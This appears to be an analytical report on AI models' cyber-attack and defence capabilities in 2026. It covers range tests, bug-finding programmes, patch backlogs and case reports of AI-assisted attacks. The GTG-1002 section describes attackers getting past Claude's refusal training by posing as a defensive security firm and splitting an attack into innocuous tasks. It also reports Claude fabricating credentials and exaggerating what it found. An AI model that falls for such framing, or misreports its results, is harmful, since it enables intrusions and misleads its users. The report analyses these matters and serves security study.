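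Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This contrast is too great to be luck, unlike the one between the two results for Mythos Preview. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that its true success rate under the same conditions is above about 78%.

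GPT-6.2 Astra was also quicker and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate implied that a full attack with a model such as GPT-5.5 would cost at least $1,000. That now looks high, although a real attack would include stages that Zero Energy left out.

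#### How far the result can be trusted

The most important missing stage is the initial break-in. A misconfigured router in the range let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an externally facing machine. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "assumed compromise". Security testers often start there deliberately, because employees do click on malicious links and lose their passwords. But the result shows only what the models can do inside a network, not whether they could have got in unaided.

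No security team or AI defender monitored or responded to alerts. A Windows feature that helps protect login secrets was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. The models' goal was to obtain such a secret, so the feature might have made the test harder. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment, which are all common in real companies. Some of these differences made the task easier, but the absence of old equipment and careless users may have made it harder, since both give an attacker more ways in.

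AISI calls the result a floor because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. That is fair as a measure of their skill, but not of how often they would succeed against a real company, where defenders could stop them. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it had switched off their cyber safeguards.

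Haigh's statement is more careful than its title. He warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and said it provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

The test didn't measure this share, so Haigh's claim also depends on what the NCSC knows about ordinary networks. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many of these, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. His inference is reasonable for companies with weak security and nobody watching at night, but much less so for a bank with a full-time security team.

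Haigh told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become urgent. AISI plans to fix the network's isolation and to test models starting from both outside and inside the network, but neither change would add a defender. It also intends to test other companies' models, The Jakarta Post reports.

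### Other tests of the newest models

Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber skills, also show a large gain between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. One of its three sets of tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
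| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, full attack workflows | 27% | 59% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The difficulty labels are therefore a poor guide to how well models will do, as are AISI's estimates of how long tasks take humans. Neither model solved any elite challenge, so these tests can still measure improvement.

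Irregular's third set of challenges includes tasks in evading detection, a skill that AISI's ranges didn't reward. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the set's 22 challenges at least once. That total doesn't show how well the model did on the evasion tasks, and solving a challenge once isn't enough for an attacker who has to stay hidden at every step.

OpenAI was concerned that its models might have seen the flaws used in an older benchmark, or exploits for them, during training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in Chrome's V8 software. Astra turned these flaws into exploits that ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit. These results apply to the version of Astra that OpenAI gives to vetted users, not the default one.

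### Tests of repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a public test called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the programs so they could tell how many the systems missed, which can't be done by counting fixes in real software.

In the final, the teams' systems together found most of the planted flaws and patched most of those they found, which was good evidence that automated repair could work on large programs. However, the systems combined language models with older tools for analysing software, so their success doesn't measure the skill of the models alone. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and the contest took place before the large gains of 2026.

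BountyBench, a 2025 academic benchmark, allows a more direct comparison because it tests attack and repair on the same flaws. The flaws come from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay people who report flaws. Each task requires an AI agent to find a flaw, or to exploit or patch one that the testers describe.

In the first results, two commercial coding agents patched a much larger share of the flaws than they exploited. Simpler agents built by the researchers did about equally well at both. All the agents were poor at finding flaws without a description. The models they used predate Mythos Preview, so the ranking may have changed. The difference between the two kinds of agent also suggests that the software around a model matters, since companies design coding agents to edit programs, which is what patching requires. And if a model's safeguards make it refuse some requests for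 exploits, it will look better at repair, relative to attack, than it really is.

Real organisations offer a harder test, because a model there has to be useful to busy people and its mistakes can interrupt their work. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform elsewhere, and describes a programme to explore the use of frontier models in defending the British government. AISI has also used frontier models to look for errors in the setup of its own research platform.

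### Are models better at attack or repair?

In BountyBench's early results, models did better at repair than at attack, while tests in cyber ranges show that models can carry out long attacks without help. The two kinds of result are hard to compare, partly because patches are harder to grade than attacks. An attack can be graded by checking whether the attacker obtained the administrator's password data.

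Repair scores are more likely than attack scores to be too high, because a bad patch can pass the tests. Suppose a website crashes when someone types a very long name. A model could stop the crash by rejecting any name longer than 20 characters. The patch would pass a test that repeats the original attack, but it would lock out customers with long names, and a long address might still crash the site. Good benchmarks also check that the program still works, but they can only check functions that someone has written a test for.

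The tasks also differ in length and in how much the tester reveals. A repair test often describes the flaw and supplies the code, whereas the models on Zero Energy had to work out their own route through several systems over many hours. The equivalent defensive task would be to protect a network for days without knowing where an attack would come from. Success at fixing one known flaw is weak evidence of how well a model would do that.

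Even if both skills were tested on identical flaws, equal scores wouldn't mean equal chances in a real conflict. For example, a company might have ten flaws and a model with a 90% chance of patching each one, while an attacker's model has a 50% chance of being able to exploit each one. Each flaw then has a 5% chance of being both unpatched and exploitable. If the flaws are independent, the attacker has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works, even though the defender's score is much higher.

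The tests therefore don't show whether models are better at attack or repair. The limited evidence suggests they are better at repair when the task involves a single known flaw in code they can read. The evidence that models can work independently on long tasks is much stronger for attack, partly because AISI's ranges have tested them only as attackers. A fairer comparison would use the same model to attack and defend a network like Zero Energy, with equal budgets for each side, and count how often the defender removed the intruder in time without stopping employees from working.

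## Finding and fixing flaws in real software

Since early 2026, software makers have used AI models to search for unknown flaws in programs people use. The search has become much faster, but confirming and reporting flaws, and writing, releasing and installing patches, still depend heavily on people.

### Finding the flaws

Mozilla's Firefox browser shows how quickly the discovery of flaws has sped up. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Of these, 14 were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview later found 271 flaws, of which 180 were high-severity, meaning an attacker could exploit them if the user visited a malicious web page. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a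 month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

These totals depend on how one counts. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that Mozilla's official notice for the April release has only 41 entries, because some entries combine many separate defects. The version that Mozilla released in November fixed almost 100 numbered flaws, so there is no sign yet that the flaws are running out.

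Firefox was part of a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. After a month, they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check that total, because publishing the details would expose users who don't yet have patches.

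One of the partners, Cloudflare, searched more than fifty of its own code repositories. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare Vulnerability Discovery Harness* describes an eight-stage system that runs about 50 "hunter" agents at once, each with a few helper agents. A hunter can write and run a small program to prove that a suspected flaw can be triggered, which saves human reviewers much of that work. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and considered the system's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

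The British government has a similar pilot, Project DROMOS, in which the NCSC uses frontier AI to look for flaws in government code. The pilot found "hundreds of potential issues", according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Because these are only potential issues, the figure can't be compared with Mozilla's count of flaws it fixed.

### Which findings are real?

Until early 2026, maintainers mostly knew AI-written security reports as "unwanted slop". Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a plausible but false report takes almost no effort to produce but a lot of time to refute. The reports have since become much more accurate, so maintainers now have to deal with large numbers of reports they can't dismiss.

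Anthropic pays six security firms to check what its models find in open-source software. The firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

That percentage overstates how useful the findings are, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The models also exaggerate how serious the flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Garrity also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic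 reported them.

### The case of curl

The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to analyse 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent hours on them and judged one to be a real vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026) saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier AI tools, and concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the hype around it "was primarily marketing".

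Those earlier tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos Preview was searching code whose easier flaws had already been fixed. Its poor result there is weak evidence about how it would do on less thoroughly examined software. Even in Firefox, which Opus 4.6 had already searched, it found hundreds more flaws. Stenberg notes that he can speak only for curl, and he considers AI tools significantly better than any traditional code analyser. His evidence weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but not the claim that AI has made flaws easier to find.

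Despite the short list, curl still had many flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October release that would fix 22 flaws, one of them only the third high-severity flaw since 2021. Mythos Preview had missed the high-severity flaw, unless the developers introduced it after May.

In November a new Anthropic service, OSS Scanner, sent the curl project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the flaw it described. Most of the reports therefore identified real bugs that were not security vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number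 it confirmed.

### Reports arrive faster than patches

Anthropic's counts for open-source software show where the process of fixing flaws stalls. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for reports and patches in May.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
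| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. In May Anthropic said the share was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing them were already overloaded. Software makers conventionally get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, so Anthropic expected many more patches soon.

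The first reason no longer explains much, because by November 2 every flaw reported by May 22 was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 61% of the flaws would still have had no known patch. Unannounced fixes and duplicate reports probably account for some of these, but are unlikely to account for most.

The May update also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. At the time of the update, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only patched flaws, it is too low, because it leaves out those still waiting for a patch.

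Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that people can later check that it hasn't altered the details. But the ledger's figures don't match the dashboard's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in the November ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates. By either count, far fewer flaws have been patched than reported.

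There is also a backlog of flaws waiting to be reported. By November, the security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of the findings they had reviewed. It sent another 3,225 to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This gets the information to maintainers sooner but leaves them to sort the real flaws from the false ones.

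Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. More than 90% of the reports it receives fall below high severity, and since October 26 it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read about those flaws before a patched version comes out, but Stenberg accepts that risk to keep the project going.

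Keeping a flaw secret also protects users less than it used to. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which one researcher used AI to find a flaw and another then found it independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If two researchers can find the same flaw, an attacker may find it too. The developers have therefore decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

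### Patches written by AI

AI can both find flaws and write patches, and it helps most when a company is repairing its own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to companies not having to coordinate with outside volunteers. The figure leaves out proposed fixes that customers rejected, so it can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate, and none of the main tools seems to have a published one.

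A few of the proposed patches that came with Anthropic's 45 reports to curl were almost exactly what the project needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the work in November, the project still hadn't dealt with 11 of the problems.

Cloudflare had trouble when it let an AI coding assistant write patches for its own bugs. It argues that developers using AI still have to test a fix and release it without breaking the surrounding code. AI also adds to the checking, because when curl announces a fix, researchers immediately use their models to look for mistakes in it and similar flaws nearby.

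Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the operating system Ubuntu, lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. A customer under attack may prefer a patch that hasn't been fully tested to none, but a hospital may prefer to wait before patching its records system.

### Getting the patch installed

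More discoveries mean more patches to install. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, including over 1,400 in October. In 2025 it released about 100 a month. Oracle now publishes its main security updates monthly instead of every three months.

Organisations can't treat all of these as urgent, so many rely on public databases to decide which to install first. About 95,000 flaws received an identification number in the first ten and a half months of 2026. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, has traditionally added details such as each flaw's severity and the products it affects. It did this for just over 42,000 flaws in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). At that pace, it would have covered fewer than half of the flaws numbered in 2026. NIST now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to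 have used and those in critical or federal government software. Users of other software have to do more of the assessment themselves.

Only about 200 of the 95,000 flaws have appeared on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The list is a sensible place to start, but a flaw gets onto it only after someone has noticed an attack that used it.

Installing every update immediately can also cause problems. Microsoft's April update could send the servers that check employees' logins into a restart loop, and the company had to issue an emergency fix. An organisation that waited a week would have avoided this problem but stayed exposed to the flaws the update fixed.

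Sometimes an organisation can't install the patch itself. Stenberg describes a call with a large American power company whose security scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's code on a Windows computer. The company asked him to update it, but another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Although the curl project had already done its part, the company still had to find out which application was responsible and wait for its maker to act.

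### The PHP flaws of October 2026

According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the security firm Calif found the PHP flaws first and had working exploits by early August. Calif combined its researchers' expertise with AI through an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws independently with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

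Both flaws are in how PHP manages memory when something goes wrong. PHP can leave damaged or outdated data behind, and a later request may use it as if it were valid. An attacker who arranges this carefully can run their own code on the server without logging in.

People had known about some of the underlying weaknesses since 2024 but had judged them too complex to exploit. Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that an attacker couldn't have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". AI contributed partly by showing that known bugs were dangerous. Projects therefore have reason to be careful with the growing number of reports they class as ordinary bugs, since a later model may find a way to exploit some of them.

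#### How disclosure went

PHP's maintainers led the work on the patches, while OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare helped with research and testing. They coordinated privately for about two months and brought in several governments, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). Cloudflare prepared firewall rules, which block malicious requests before they reach a website, and switched them on about nine hours before the announcement. A firewall can protect sites whose owners have done nothing, including those on Cloudflare's free plan, but only against attacks that match its rules.

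Attackers knew about the flaws before the announcement. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the ten hours beforehand, and Amazon detected early attempts too. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attackers learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked the information, since many organisations were preparing for the announcement, or the attackers may have found the flaws themselves, as Calif and Wiz had done separately. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement.

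#### Did the attacks work?

Accounts differ on whether any of the attacks succeeded. Amazon described the flaws as "now being broadly exploited in the wild", but in a WIRED article published three days after the announcement, the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful exploitation. Calif's Ryan Austin thought exploitation didn't yet look widespread. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, because security companies sometimes call an attempt "exploitation" whether or not it works. The Foundation's statement is only modestly reassuring, because the Foundation can't see what happens on other people's servers.

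It is also unclear how quickly websites became safe. Many owners depend on a hosting company to update PHP for them. The flaws go back more than ten years. ConsumerAffairs' *Critical PHP flaws prompt urgent warning for website owners* (2026) reports that sites using PHP 8.1 or older had to upgrade or get a special fix from their supplier. There doesn't appear to be a public count of how many sites have done either.

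The US National Security Agency recommended taking systems offline if their owners couldn't patch them promptly. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution while it installed the updates. Then, on October 23, Cloudflare reported that the PHP project had announced a related flaw that affected even fully updated sites and would be fixed only in the next regular release.

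The case supports the optimists in one respect, because defenders found the flaws and had patches ready before large-scale attacks began. But the patches came more than ten weeks after Calif's first exploits, and attackers launched tens of thousands of attempts within an hour of the announcement.

### Why automated defence is harder than automated attack

Defenders could respond faster if AI agents installed patches, blocked suspicious connections and isolated infected computers without waiting for a person. Dave Chismon of the NCSC sees the obstacles to this as mostly organisational, not technical, and warned that defenders' mistakes can cause outages. For example, an agent that blocks an unfamiliar connection to a shop's payment system prevents a theft if the connection belongs to an intruder, but leaves the shop unable to take payments if it belongs to a supplier that nobody had documented.

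A simple calculation shows when blocking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the connection is hostile, *L* the loss that blocking an attack would prevent, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate connection. Blocking is better on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

If an attack would cost £1 million and a mistaken block would cost £10,000, the defender's agent should block a connection once the chance that it is hostile reaches about 1%. If a mistaken block would also cost £1 million, the agent should wait until an attack is more likely than not. An attacker's agent has no comparable cost to consider.

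Organisations rarely know how much harm a mistaken block would do, and much of the research Chismon wants would help them find out. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* gives two of his examples. AI might analyse traffic records to prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, or examine a program to identify every network connection it could ever make. If a program never needs to contact the internet, an agent can safely stop it from doing so.

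Until such proofs exist, the NCSC advises organisations to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky first. In these tasks, the AI often advises a person instead of changing a system. Searching for flaws is also fairly safe, since testers can examine an application before it goes live and give their findings to its developers. This helps explain why AI has sped up discovery so much more than response. Chismon warns organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way and not wait for automated defence.

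### Britain's planned Cyber Shield

The British government wants to solve some of these problems with Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence. In spring 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was "laying the groundwork" for it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. In July the NCSC described a system in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks in real time.

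ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes a plan for AI agents that would first find flaws and threats, then repair flaws automatically, and eventually detect and contain break-ins. Each organisation would keep control of the agents on its own systems. The plan also includes scanning important British internet addresses for exposed flaws and automatically blocking websites known to be malicious.

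The early parts look much more achievable than the later ones. Scanning changes nothing on the systems it examines, and mistakenly blocking one website usually does limited damage. Repairing a live hospital or power system raises all the difficulties Chismon describes, and the NCSC would have to persuade many separate organisations to accept the risk. The NCSC acknowledges "significant delivery challenges", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

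The NCSC's annual review in November 2026 described Cyber Shield as a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the core platform and data, and private companies build the defensive tools. Organisations therefore can't count on it to protect them from the models that attackers will have in 2027.

The NCSC doesn't expect automated repair to be enough even when it works. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) summarises the NCSC's view that the long-term answer is technology that prevents whole classes of flaws. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, are designed to prevent errors like the two in PHP. But Stenberg calculates that such a language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026.

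## Case reports of attacks carried out with AI

Criminals and government spies have been using AI models in attacks since at least 2025. Reports of these attacks show how AI performs against real organisations, some of which have the human defenders that AISI's simulated networks lack. But the people who report an attack have usually seen only part of it, so the value of each report depends on who wrote it and how they learned about the attack.

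### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

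People chose the targets and made the most important decisions. Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, and collected passwords and data. It did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Claude's refusal training failed to stop the campaign. The attackers used two tricks that are hard for any filter to catch. They told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

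Account monitoring caught the campaign, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company also added new classifiers. Anthropic maintains that its safeguards are "generally effective". One campaign can't confirm or refute that, because nobody outside the company knows how many others the safeguards stopped.

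The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret. If it means the share of labour that Claude did, the same staff could run at most 5 times as many attacks at 80%, and 10 times as many at 90%. Claude's mistakes would have reduced this gain. According to ICAEW's *November cyber roundup*, Claude made up usernames and passwords, and claimed to have extracted secret information that was in fact public. If an attack takes 100 hours by hand and Claude does 90 hours' worth of the work, people have 10 hours left to do. Spending another 10 hours checking Claude's claims would cut the gain from 10 times to 5. If the figure instead means the share of commands sent, it is a poor measure of the labour saved, because a program can send thousands of trivial commands for every decision a person makes.

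Critics complained that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account, because the company didn't name the victims or publish technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security firms could have looked for in their own records. Anthropic is therefore the only source for the attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure. The story also advertises Claude by describing its skill at hacking. But Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had let a foreign government's hackers through, which no company would do lightly. It is reasonable to believe that the campaign took place but to treat the exact percentage with caution.

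### More than 600 firewalls with weak passwords

Amazon discovered a very different campaign in early 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker who wanted money and used several commercial AI services. Between January 11 and February 18, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are Fortinet firewalls that control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

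The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls themselves. A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, would probably have stopped most of these break-ins.

The attacker used AI to plan and manage the campaign. In some networks, the attacker broke into Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a company's user accounts, and stole password databases. The attacker also targeted backup systems, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* (2026). This would be consistent with preparing for ransomware, because a company with working backups has less reason to pay.

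The AI services' safeguards didn't prevent any of this, but ordinary security often stopped the attacker. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, as saying that the attacker "simply moved on to softer targets" after meeting a well-defended network. He thinks AI gave the attacker efficiency and scale rather than deeper skill. The 600 appliances were firewalls, and getting into a firewall is much easier than taking over the network behind it.

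It is unclear how much of the campaign needed AI. For decades, criminals have guessed passwords with simple programs that can try many devices a day. AI probably helped more after the break-ins, because every network is different and the attacker had to work out what to do in each one.

### Automated attack tools since September 2026

By autumn 2026 attackers no longer had to assemble their own AI tools. On November 24 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs written for penetration testers that let a language model run an attack through multiple agents. Since September the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in attacks that use AI, and organisations in several sectors have reported incidents involving these frameworks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

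ARTEX, which a developer released for free in July 2026, is the framework the NCSC sees most. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands for specialised agents, which need very little further help. Attackers had begun using it by August. The developer, who said it was for authorised testing, withdrew it on October 8, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

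The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attacks exploit or in the individual tools the agents use. The change is that an agent works faster than a person, tries everything, learns from each failure immediately and costs little to run. The damage so far includes service outages and breached systems, according to the NCSC statement quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

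Most of the weaknesses aren't software flaws that a patch can fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked passwords, unchanged default passwords and badly configured systems. Faster patching therefore does little against these attacks, because an organisation that installs every update within an hour could still lose its data to someone with a leaked password.

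The FBI's list of methods is broader and includes exploiting SQL injection and similar flaws in victims' own web applications. These types of flaw are "nothing new", but a particular flaw in an application that a company wrote for itself may never have been found before, and no software maker will send the company a patch for it.

Counts of the attack frameworks don't show how large the "marked rise" is. The security company Infrawatch found attack frameworks running on 8,105 computers, while the FBI cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible from the internet. Both counts may include systems run by legitimate testers, and the FBI says the figure it cites misses installations behind firewalls.

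#### Noise and speed

Both agencies describe these attacks as noisy, meaning they generate a lot of suspicious traffic. The NCSC considers them easy to detect for now but warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. The FBI is less reassuring, because some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

A company whose security staff work from nine to five on weekdays could miss such an attack. A three-hour attack that starts at a random time of the week has about a 67% chance of beginning and ending while the office is closed. Alerts are useful only if a person or an automatic system responds to them in time.

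According to the FBI, security software on victims' computers automatically blocked attempts by the attackers to move on to the servers that control user accounts. In at least one case, ARTEX listed which Windows machines lacked a particular security product, presumably to find easier targets. These reports support the view that results from AISI's undefended ranges overstate how often an attack would succeed against a company with good defences.

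The NCSC also recommends traps, such as a false password or file planted where no legitimate user would go. Any attempt to use one reveals an intruder and wastes some of the agent's time and budget.

#### Which models the attackers use

Attackers can connect ARTEX to Claude or GPT, but the FBI reports that they mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It says they do so because these models are cheap and capable enough, and show no visible safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing.

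Attackers' choice of DeepSeek over Claude and GPT is modest evidence for the weak claim about safeguards. If Claude and GPT helped attackers as readily as DeepSeek does, more attackers might pay for the stronger models. But price alone could explain the choice, and attackers who switch to DeepSeek still carry out attacks.

Other attackers get hosted models without paying for them. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers, and Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys that customers' programs use to reach AI models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that in the most prominent campaign Amazon saw in October and early November, "stolen keys paid for" the AI that hunted for more keys. Account bans are a weak defence against this, because when a developer blocks a stolen key, the customer loses access and the attacker switches to another.

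#### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on October 22, 2026. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, later called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He did not name the tool or the attackers. Politico reported the use of ARTEX, which it said the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, had identified.

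The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution, which may have caused part of the disruption. Regnier said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole". That wording does not rule out a smaller breach, and the Commission did notify some affected individuals.

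The phrase "AI generated" doesn't specify how much the AI did. If the attackers used ARTEX, its agents could have done nearly everything after a person typed in the goal, or a skilled team could have used the agents only to look for a way in.

#### Banks and backup customers

ARTEX has done more measurable damage in South Korea, where the FBI reports the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. The attacker, a Chinese speaker, also used agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. If that is right, Claude's safeguards failed to prevent another serious attack a year after GTG-1002.

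In October attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service many other businesses use. According to one news article, the FBI says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, but Microsoft described 2,250 as the number the attackers tried to enter, and the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that they did enter. If both counts cover the same customers, the attackers are known to have entered only about 7% of the environments they tried.

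Counts of one Chinese espionage group's victims differ just as much. The article reports that the group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, compromised at least nine organisations with ARTEX, while The Vanguard USA reports that it breached about 140 targets. The two may be counting different things, such as organisations and individual systems, so neither figure is a safe basis for conclusions.

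### An intrusion that nobody ordered

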